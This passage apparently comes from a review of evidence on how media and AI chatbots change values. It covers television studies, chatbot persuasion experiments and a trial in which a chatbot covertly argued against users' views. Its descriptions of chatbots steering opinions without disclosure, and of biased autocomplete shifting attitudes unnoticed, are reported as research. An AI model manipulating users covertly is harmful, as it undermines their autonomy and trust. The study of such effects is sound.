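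These checks make the result credible but do not prove it. If a clinic or a paved road arrived in the same year as the transmitter, its effect could pass every check, although the controls for wealth and medical staff would remove part of that effect. Because areas received Globo at different dates, the regression also partly compares areas that have just received it with areas that already had it. If the effect were still growing in the early areas, this comparison would understate it in the late ones. The effect levelled off quickly, so this distortion is probably small.

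Globo's transmitters also carried news, football and advertisements, so La Ferrara and colleagues checked whether the novelas themselves mattered by looking at what parents named their children. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for babies born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it. The arrival of a rival network, SBT, which showed mostly imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no detectable effect on births. Globo's effect was also stronger among women within four years of the age of that year's heroine, a pattern that other local changes, such as a new road, would not explain.

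The paper calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. And because the census has no questions about attitudes, it can't show what changed in the women's minds. They may have come to value family size differently, or they may have already wanted fewer children and seen for the first time that people could live that way.

### Cable television in Indian villages

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) used a survey that asked about attitudes in 180 rural Indian villages between 2001 and 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages in that period, and Jensen and Oster compared changes there with changes in the other villages. They report that where cable arrived, women's autonomy improved, more girls enrolled in school, and births fell, mainly because women spaced them further apart. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years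 of education. Attitudes to gender in the villages with cable moved much closer to those in towns.

Effects this large from 21 villages call for some caution. Cable operators go where they expect customers, and villages with money to spend may be changing in other ways too. Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results, but three years is a short period for judging a trend.

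A woman who watches dramas about city families may also learn which answers an educated interviewer hopes to hear. Her survey answers would then change even if her view of her own marriage did not. This is the shift in τ that makes surveys hard to compare across years. School enrolment and births are less affected by this problem because they don't depend on what anyone thinks the interviewer wants. A study of AI and values would gain a lot from pairing its questionnaire with such records.

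### Fox News and the vote

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, started in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies offered it in 20% of US towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared election results in 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in presidential elections where the channel was available. They argue that, among towns with similar characteristics, chance largely determined which ones had the channel by 2000.

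A gain of half a percentage point is about a tenth of the smallest change that an ordinary pair of national surveys can detect. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect it because they had vote totals for whole towns.

The channel's persuasive effect on its own viewers is much less certain. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) estimates that it persuaded 3% to 28% of them to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured. A made-up example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose the channel raised a town's Republican vote by 0.5 points, and half of its viewers would have voted Republican anyway. If it reached 4% of the town, then 2% of the town was open to persuasion, and a quarter of those people changed their vote. If it reached 20%, then 10% was open to persuasion, and only one in twenty changed. Estimates for AI would have the same uncertainty, since the "audience" could mean the people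 who open a chatbot every day or everyone who has ever read an AI summary.

The paper also leaves open how long the effect lasts. Viewers might learn to allow for the channel's slant, and the effect would then fade.

Cable companies may have added Fox News where voters were already moving to the right. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, got around this problem by using differences in the channel's number between local cable systems, since people watch a channel more when it has a convenient place in the line-up. They estimate that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among viewers whom its position led to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week.

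Martin and Yurukoglu checked whether cable companies had given Fox News better channel positions in conservative towns. They looked at satellite subscribers, who live in the same places as cable subscribers and resemble them but don't use the local cable line-up. If cable companies had favored Fox News in conservative towns, satellite subscribers there would also have watched more of it. Martin and Yurukoglu found no relationship between the channel's local cable position and how much satellite subscribers watched it.

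The estimate applies to people whose viewing depends on the channel number, not to those who would seek out Fox News at any number. The first few minutes of viewing may matter more or less than the rest, so we can't multiply 0.3 points by 24 and conclude that an hour a week has a seven-point effect.

To estimate the effects of larger changes, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which voters choose news that suits them, then shift their views towards what they watch. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a channel would swing vote shares by up to 6% or 7% in later years, which was more than he and Martin had expected. That figure depends much more on assumptions about how people choose news and change their views than the 0.3-point estimate does.

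### West German television in the East

In communist East Germany, the terrain blocked West German television signals in some areas, including the valley around Dresden. Hartmann points out in *Mixed Signals from the West* that regions with and without a signal had similar traits before 1989, and that few people moved during the communist period, so few families had chosen where to live based on what they wanted to watch.

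Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, used a survey from the late 1980s to compare East Germans with and without access to West German television. Those with access were more inclined to believe that effort rather than luck determines success in life. In a panel that followed East Germans through the 1990s, the difference seemed to last up to ten years after reunification.

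Of all the television studies, this one comes closest to the question of lasting value change, because belief in effort is close to what Schwartz calls achievement. After 1990, everyone in the East could watch the same channels, so current viewing probably doesn't explain the gap. Television may have shaped people's outlook while they were young, as Inglehart's theory would suggest. But a regional difference unrelated to television would also have lasted. La Ferrara and colleagues could look at births in the years before Globo arrived, but Hennighausen's data start decades after West German broadcasts began, so she couldn't check whether beliefs in the two kinds of region had differed before then.

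Other researchers have used the same accident of geography. *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations* links West German television to higher material aspirations, and a dissertation by Hartmann links it to less xenophobia and more concern about pollution. These results are not independent evidence that television changed East Germans, because they all rely on roughly the same regional comparison. If people around Dresden differed from other East Germans for a reason unrelated to television, that reason could produce all of these results.

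Kern and Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime. This was surprising because many political scientists believed that foreign media weaken authoritarian governments, and West German news was unflattering to the communist one. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, which made life in the East more bearable. The direction of an effect therefore can't be predicted from content alone. If an assistant's answers lean towards individual ambition, its users won't necessarily become more ambitious, particularly if they mostly use it for chores.

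### What happened when students could avoid the censor

Television studies compare places because nobody could assign a signal to one household and not to the next, but researchers can assign internet access person by person. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students 18 months of free access to tools for getting around Chinese internet censorship and left others with the censored internet. They also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit blocked Western news sites, for four months. The researchers could see which foreign sites these students visited, so they did not have to rely on what students remembered or were willing to admit.

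Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Students who were also encouraged to read it did, and they kept reading after the encouragement stopped. So their earlier avoidance was not due to settled indifference. Most likely, they hadn't known what the news would offer them.

Reading it made the students more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving the country, according to the American Economic Association. Across all outcomes combined, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile, according to a summary by Lantern. If the answers follow a bell curve, that is about 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect by the standards of this field. This is the combined effect of access and encouragement on students at universities in one city.

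A researcher who had compared only students with and without the tools might have concluded that uncensored news has no influence. Some people with access don't use it, so a study that counts everyone with access as exposed will understate any effect on those who do. The design also let Chen and Yang measure spillovers directly. Students passed on what they had learned to others, but the effect was small. They conclude that censorship could survive even if many citizens had a way around it.

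Lack of demand is much less of a problem with chatbots, since half of American adults already use them. But people who use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may never discuss anything with it that relates to their values, so hours of use could be as poor a measure of exposure as access was in Beijing.

### Turning a feed on and turning it off

Social media companies use algorithms to select and order what each user sees. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change altered how much political content people saw and made them spend less time on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. By contrast, when people gave up Facebook altogether in a 2018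 experiment, their political polarisation fell. In a 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Donald Trump, though the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The Meta experiment tested what happens when people lose an algorithm they have used for years. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that this covered only half of the question. In the summer of 2023, they tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off on X, where users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some had to switch the algorithm on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

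Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative than those who stayed, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. An equal and opposite effect would have lowered the index by about 0.12 SD, but the estimate was a rise of 0.02. This group was about three times as large as the first, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference.

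The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw under each setting. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by conservatives and by political activists than the chronological feed, and less than half as many from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even after they turned it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more conservative posts than those of people who had not.

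Random assignment makes the comparison within each starting group sound, but the starting feeds themselves were not randomly assigned. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. People who had deliberately avoided the algorithmic feed may still differ from the rest in some way that a survey doesn't capture, such as a wish for control, and may react to that feed differently.

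The asymmetry matters for research on AI because the easiest experiments take the technology away. A researcher might pay people to stop using chatbots for a month, or study a temporary government ban, such as Italy's on ChatGPT. If users' attitudes stayed the same, the technology might have had no influence, or its influence might have outlasted its use. To tell which, researchers need to study people who are just starting to use chatbots.

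The experiment on X changed people's attitudes to matters in the news, but not their party loyalty or the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one. Values are broader than any of these, and the experiment lasted only seven weeks. But neither it nor Meta's experiment could show how years of an algorithmic feed affect someone who grows up with it.

### From transmitters to chatbots

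The Brazilian design won't work for chatbots in its original form. OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world on a single day, so towns can't be ordered by when it arrived. In La Ferrara and colleagues' regression, the variable for chatbots would switch from 0 to 1 in every area in the same year. The year effect also changes everywhere at once, so the regression could not separate the two with any amount of data.

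People do vary in how much they use chatbots and which one they use. Because both are choices, researchers need something that influences the choice but has no other connection with values. Following Chen and Yang, a researcher could give free subscriptions, and a month of encouragement to use them, to randomly chosen people who don't yet use a chatbot. An employer's software contract could play the same role as the channel number. It may determine which assistant the office staff consult all day, much as a cable company's line-up affected how often people came across Fox News. Firms that pick different assistants may also employ different sorts of people. As with the satellite check, researchers can test for this by looking at warehouse workers at the same firms, who don't have the software. If the assistant is causing the difference in the office staff's values, the warehouse workers should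 not differ in the same way.

Comparisons between individuals largely miss the effects people have on one another, a problem the television studies mostly avoided by comparing areas. When a whole area receives a signal, the effect on the area includes whatever viewers pass on to neighbours without a set. On average over the period, 41% of Brazilian households owned a television. If the 0.03 fewer children per woman came entirely from those households, the effect on them was about 0.07. If everyone was affected equally, through conversation or by watching at a neighbour's home, the effect was 0.03 for owners and non-owners alike. The effect on the area is 0.03 in both cases, and that is the relevant figure for measuring change in a society. An experiment that gives chatbots to scattered individuals measures the effect on them but misses most of what they pass on to others.

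Researchers also find it harder to know what chatbot users are exposed to. La Ferrara and colleagues could read the plots of the novelas and count the characters' children. A chatbot's answers depend on the user and the question, and nobody else normally sees them. Gauthier and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because each user's feed was different. The browser extension solved it, but only for the minority who agreed to install it.

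Chatbots could still move many people's values in the same direction. Globo had a near-monopoly on novelas, and a handful of companies now supply most of the answers that people get from AI. If their models share a leaning, it will appear in millions of conversations on unrelated subjects, just as small families appeared in plots that weren't about family size. An assistant that goes along with each user's views could also push people further apart without changing the average. The television studies had less reason to look for that effect, because every viewer saw the same episode.

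How quickly a product changes also affects what a study can measure. The heroines of Brazilian novelas had few children for more than three decades, so an estimate that pooled those years measured a fairly constant influence. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. AI companies replace their models every few months. If one version moved its users 0.05 SD towards security and the next moved them 0.05 SD away from it, a study that covered both for equal periods would find no effect, even though each version had one. Researchers therefore need to record which model people used and when. With that record, they could use a new release to measure a model's effects, because the release changes what one assistant's users are exposed to on a known date, and users of competing assistants can serve as a comparison group.

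## What one conversation with a chatbot does to values

Experimenters can randomly assign who talks with a chatbot and question everyone a few minutes later, whereas television researchers had to find their comparison groups. Most of these chatbot experiments measure attitudes or judgments about particular acts. Rahman and colleagues' September 2026 experiment comes closest to testing value change because it measured value priorities with Schwartz's questionnaire.

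### A shift that faded by the next task

Each of the 200 participants worked through three dilemmas that strangers had posted on Reddit. One was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling had signed a tenancy agreement two hours away. In all three, the person had to weigh something he wanted for himself against what he owed his family or partner. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote the advice they would give and answered a different third of the 57-item questionnaire.

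The study introduced AI at the second dilemma, which three-quarters of the participants discussed with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people reason without arguing for any value, recommending an action or settling the dilemma, and the instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things to consider. Participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

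The other 50 people, the control group, read a text of about 350 words on the same screen, under the same "AI assistant" label, with nowhere to type. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma. Like the people who chatted, the control group saw AI text, wrote advice and answered a questionnaire straight afterwards, so those things can't explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers scored each person by taking the average priority they gave to the personal half of Schwartz's circle and subtracting the average they gave to the social half. They then used difference-in-differences, which meant measuring how much each group's score had changed since the first dilemma and subtracting the readers' change from each chat group's change. People were assigned to the groups at random, so there is little reason to doubt that the groups' scores would have changed by the same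 amount without the conversation.

All the groups began on the social side of zero. After the second dilemma, the ChatGPT group had moved 0.43 points further towards the personal side than the readers, the Claude group 0.38 and the Gemini group 0.31. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, these differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.08.

The result therefore depended on when the researchers measured people's priorities. If they had measured them only after the conversation, they could have reported that ten minutes with a chatbot moves people's values by almost half a standard deviation, but they would have found no change if they had measured only at the end of the session, after a last phase that took about six minutes.

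The readers' scores also drifted towards the personal side throughout the session. Between the last two questionnaires they rose by 0.11 points, while the chat groups' scores fell back by 0.20 to 0.27, so about a third of the narrowing of the gap between them came from the readers' rise. The chat groups ended the session some way from where they had started, and without the readers as a control group, the researchers could have mistaken that change for a lasting effect of AI.

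Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (power and achievement), which rose by more than half a point relative to the readers. The adjusted score for self-transcendence (concern for others) fell, but a rise in one adjusted score forces a fall in at least one other, and the raw ratings for self-transcendence changed little.

It's less clear what about the conversation caused this. The chat groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second phase, while the readers spent 9, so part of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. The chatbots could also raise new considerations, which the readers' text did not.

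The shift may have faded because time had passed or because the dilemma had changed. If the conversation made achievement matter more to someone only in connection with the job offer, the shift might return whenever they thought about the offer again. Nobody went back to the second dilemma, so the experiment didn't test this. Even a shift that lasts a few minutes could matter if someone accepts the job in that time and then lives in the new city for years.

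Long before chatbots, experimenters could change the priorities people reported, usually by drawing their attention to a particular value. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects. They also cite a single 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, whose effect on reported values was still detectable four weeks later.

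### Moral judgments two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot meant to change people's minds. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral they found eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the conversations the chatbot tried to change the rating, and in the other four it discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

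| What the chatbot did | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. Opinions on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently.

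The Hong Kong experiment and Rahman and colleagues' experiment measured different things, which may explain why the effect faded only in the latter. Participants in Hong Kong rated the same acts each time, so they may have remembered the argument about the manager. A person can become and remain more lenient towards one manager without changing how they weigh loyalty against fairness in the rest of life. The paper's title calls these judgments moral values, but each is about one particular act, which makes them closer to attitudes in Schwartz's sense.

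The published effect sizes are very large, from 0.7 SD to more than 2 SD, partly because the first ratings in each of the top two rows were close together, all on one side of the midpoint. The same shift equals more SDs when ratings are less spread out. In a pilot study, individual ratings of these acts had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. By that measure, the immediate shift was about 0.2 SD towards leniency and 0.5 SD towards strictness.

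There is a more serious difficulty in how the chatbot chose its side. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings contain some random error, so an unusually high one tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The first ratings averaged about 5.8. If a person's two ratings of the same act have a correlation of 0.7, acts first rated 7.5 should on average receive

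5.8 + 0.7 × (7.5 − 5.8) ≈ 7.0

the second time, with no persuasion at all. That would account for the whole immediate shift towards leniency. By the same formula, acts first rated 3.2 would rise to about 4.0, which is less than the 4.4 observed.

The harmless chats don't rule out regression to the mean, because nobody sorted those acts by their first rating, so high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would have cancelled out. People probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so the true correlation between the two ratings may have been well above 0.7 and the problem smaller. After two weeks they remember less, so regression to the mean would grow, as the shifts did. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A cleaner design would choose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random.

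The two kinds of chat differed in subject as well as intent. A balanced conversation about the manager might also have changed people's ratings, and a comparison with chats about cats and dogs can't rule that out.

### Influence that people did not notice

An assistant can influence people without presenting an argument. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues had people write about contested issues with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

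The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports that 2,582 people took part in the study of a biased AI writing assistant. Many did not recognise the bias or realise that it had influenced them, but their attitudes still moved towards the assistant's position. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias both before and after they wrote, and that neither warning helped. In a review of research on such assistants, Rahman and colleagues add that an interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

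One possible reason is that people infer what they think partly from what they have written. In the experiment with the three dilemmas, participants reused words and ideas from their own chats when they wrote their advice. But how much a person reused did not explain how far their priorities shifted, so this reuse is at most part of the reason.

These experiments are evidence against tracing changes in values to AI by simply asking people whether it has changed their minds. Most of Naaman's participants could not have said whether it had. In Hong Kong, people found the chatbot that was trying to persuade them no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Rahman and colleagues' participants rated the chatbots on seven measures, including likeability and trust, and the ratings did not predict whose priorities had changed.

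Most commercial assistants, unlike Naaman's tool, are presumably not biased by design. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the leaning that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o has when it isn't told to take sides. Their 1,912 participants resembled the US population in several respects. Each read summaries of two events, the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments at American universities. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read one of three GPT-4o versions, which were factually accurate but differed in emphasis.

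Afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default version 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. Readers of the version that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write from a liberal standpoint averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative one 3.36. Compared with Wikipedia, the default version moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one.

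Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because people might well have used it if they had not asked a chatbot. But it has its own emphasis, and the experiment would have given the same result if GPT-4o's summaries were perfectly balanced and Wikipedia leaned slightly to the right.

The default effect, at 0.14 SD, is also close to the limit of what the sample could detect. With about 480 readers for each version, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default version among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. The smaller groups could explain this, but a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The finding needs repeating with more events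 and more readers.

### What is left after a month

According to a press release on AlphaGalileo, the effects of the historical summaries were modest but could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how quickly each effect fades.

The best evidence on whether these effects last comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and measured participants' agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o raised agreement by 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the conversation moved people by about 10 points and the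 message by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or around 4 points.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let e be the shift from one conversation and f the share of it that remains when the next one takes place. After many conversations that push the same way, the total shift is

e + f × e + f² × e + … = e / (1 − f).

With one conversation a month and f = 0.4, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 81% remains after a week, so weekly conversations would add up to about five times the single effect. If nothing survives until the next conversation, as with the priorities that faded by the next task, f is 0 and the total never exceeds the single effect, e. For an effect the size of GPT-4o's default summaries, the total would be 0.14 SD if nothing survives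 and about 0.7 SD if 81% survives from week to week.

The higher figures depend on the conversations returning to the same issue and on the tenth persuading as much as the first, which seems unlikely once someone has heard the arguments. A single follow-up measurement can't show whether an effect fades at a constant rate or drops at first and then levels off.

Political attitudes may also be a poor guide to values. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different strategies and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. If information was the main thing that persuaded people, these conversations may have changed their attitudes without changing their values. (The information may be false, since the methods that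 made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.) The 36% to 42% therefore describes how long a changed opinion about a policy lasts, and is not an estimate for values such as security or achievement.

The evidence on persistence also comes from one model. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. Persistence could differ between versions too.

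### Chatbots compared with leaflets

In most of these studies of political conversations, the comparison group heard no argument, which made it easy for the chatbot to do better. A trial of chatbot conversations about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. HPV causes cervical and other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose child had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether their child had.

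One group of parents received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their government's health material. Two more groups talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had instructed it to encourage vaccination and told it why each parent was hesitant. It wrote in its usual style to one of these groups and kept its replies short and chatty with the other. All the parents then rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year.

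Compared with no message, the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate their child by 0.48 SD in its usual style and 0.33 SD in a chatty style. The official written material raised it by 0.53 SD. The difference between that and the chatbot's usual style is well within the margin of error, so it is fair to conclude that the chatbot had no advantage over the written material. Without the written-material group, the trial would have been counted as evidence of AI's persuasive power. After 45 days, neither chatbot style had a detectable effect on intentions, while the written material still had a modest one. Parents in all the groups were about equally likely to report that their child had been vaccinated.

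The very different lengths of the written texts may help explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in writing. The political message had 200 words, while the health material had about 600 to 700. The chatbot gave parents about 820 words on average in its usual style and 370 in a chatty style, which was less persuasive. Conversation may persuade more partly because it gives people more information, which a good leaflet can also do.

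The trial may even overstate how persuasive the chatbots were. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups gave no rating afterwards, compared with 10% of those who received no message and 13% of those given the official material. Many of the missing parents had started the session but left before the end. If they left because the chatbot annoyed them, the parents who stayed were easier to persuade. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers from other information about each parent, which helps only if that information predicts how the parent would have reacted.

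The comparison with the leaflet is more useful for attributing a change in attitudes to AI. Parents who don't ask a chatbot about a vaccine may read a health service's website or talk to a doctor. AI changes a society's attitudes to the extent that its answers have a different effect from those sources, and comparing a chatbot with getting no information doesn't measure that difference.

### How far the results carry

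The priorities people report after a conversation may not be settled values. By the standard Kiley and Vaisey applied to survey panels, the shift towards personal focus was short-lived. It would also be hard to detect in a national survey, because if one respondent in twenty had just had such a conversation, the national average would move by about 0.02 standard deviations.

Repeated use, which none of these experiments tested, might have a different result. Someone who consults a chatbot about every difficult decision would make many decisions during the minutes when they give achievement more weight, and might come to see themselves as a person who puts their career first.

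The participants also didn't represent the public, though random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair. Most had signed up for paid surveys, and those in Hong Kong were 23 years old on average. Only 8 of the 200 Americans who discussed dilemmas were 65 or older, too few to show whether older people react differently. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift towards personal focus reflects the models' leaning towards the priorities of rich Western countries. An all-American sample is a poor test of that idea, and it would be better to repeat the experiment in countries where people start further towards the social side.

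Finally, the researchers chose the dilemma, political issue or vaccine to be discussed, and often told the chatbot which side to take. Outside an experiment, most people may never discuss the death penalty with a chatbot, just as the students in Beijing did not visit blocked news sites until somebody encouraged them to. The parents who abandoned the vaccine chat would probably not have started one at home. This suggests that the experiments overstate the effect of ordinary use.

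There is also reason to expect the opposite, because people who choose to consult a chatbot often bring a decision of their own. They may tell it more than they would tell a researcher, return to it several times in a week and act on what they conclude. Participants who advised a stranger about a job in another city could stop thinking about him once the session ended.

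## Field experiments over weeks, and the step to a whole society

None of those experiments let people use a chatbot for their own purposes. To study such use, researchers have to give participants an assistant for weeks and let them choose most of the topics. This costs far more than a ten-minute conversation, and many participants drop out. Existing trials suggest that ordinary use moves opinions much less than a staged debate does, but they are too short to show whether small shifts accumulate.

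### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without disclosing this. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

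Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot's side depended on each person's earlier view, as it did in Hong Kong, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion. Comparing these people with those who used the unmodified chatbot removes this effect, because both groups' answers should drift back towards the average by the same amount.

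Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment. Participants talked with one of four models, which tried to change their minds about immigration or about raising the US minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. After 500 seconds, the survey automatically moved them on and immediately asked for their opinion, so everyone in the chatbot groups had encountered the argument and had no time to forget it before answering.

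In ordinary use, the average effect depends on how many people meet the argument at all:

average effect = share who meet the argument × effect on those who do.

If the hidden argument was as persuasive as the open one, but only 9% of people raised the topic, the average effect would be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03 SD. If everyone raised it, the hidden argument must have been very weak. Which explanation is right matters for values, because they come up more often. Many people may never mention a given economic policy to a chatbot, but advice about work, study or family nearly always touches on achievement, security or benevolence. An assistant with a leaning on those values would have far more opportunities to influence users. But a settled value is probably harder to change than an opinion about one policy.

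Kalla's chatbot always argued against its user's view, and people may respond differently to an assistant that agrees with them. It therefore pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If a whole country used it, the two sides would move slightly closer together and the national average might not change. A commercial assistant with one leaning would push everyone the same way, so 0.034 SD is not an estimate of how far such an assistant would move a society's average. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of using AI, since every group had a chatbot.

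The estimate is also imprecise. With about 1,050 people in each group and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's answers before and after, the standard error would be about 0.03 SD. By that rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.1 SD. The trial is good evidence that the hidden effect was small, but much weaker evidence of its exact size.

Other writers had reached a similar view from less direct evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI's persuasive ability translates easily into real-world influence. The lack of visible effects is evidence against very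 large effects, but it is poor evidence against a shift of 0.034 SD, which an ordinary national survey would miss.

### A month of daily conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

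They detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Heavy use may not have caused that pattern, because nobody was assigned to use the chatbot heavily. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonely and talk to the chatbot for an hour a day because of the break-up. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for a break-up in week two. The same problem would affect any claim that heavy use changes people's values. To avoid it, a trial would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by randomly setting a different daily limit for each person.

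The trial found no effect of the assigned conditions, but that result also has limits. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show how a month without one would have compared. With about 330 people assigned to each type of topic, the smallest difference the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly 0.2 SD, before any adjustment for people's initial answers. That is about six times Kalla's figure.

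A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect on a different outcome, whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both. The change depended on what participants had discussed.

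| Assigned subject | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people who discussed personal matters and fell by 1.2 points among those who did not, a difference-in-differences of 12.8 points. Among people who could talk about anything, which is closest to normal use, the corresponding figure was 10.7 points.

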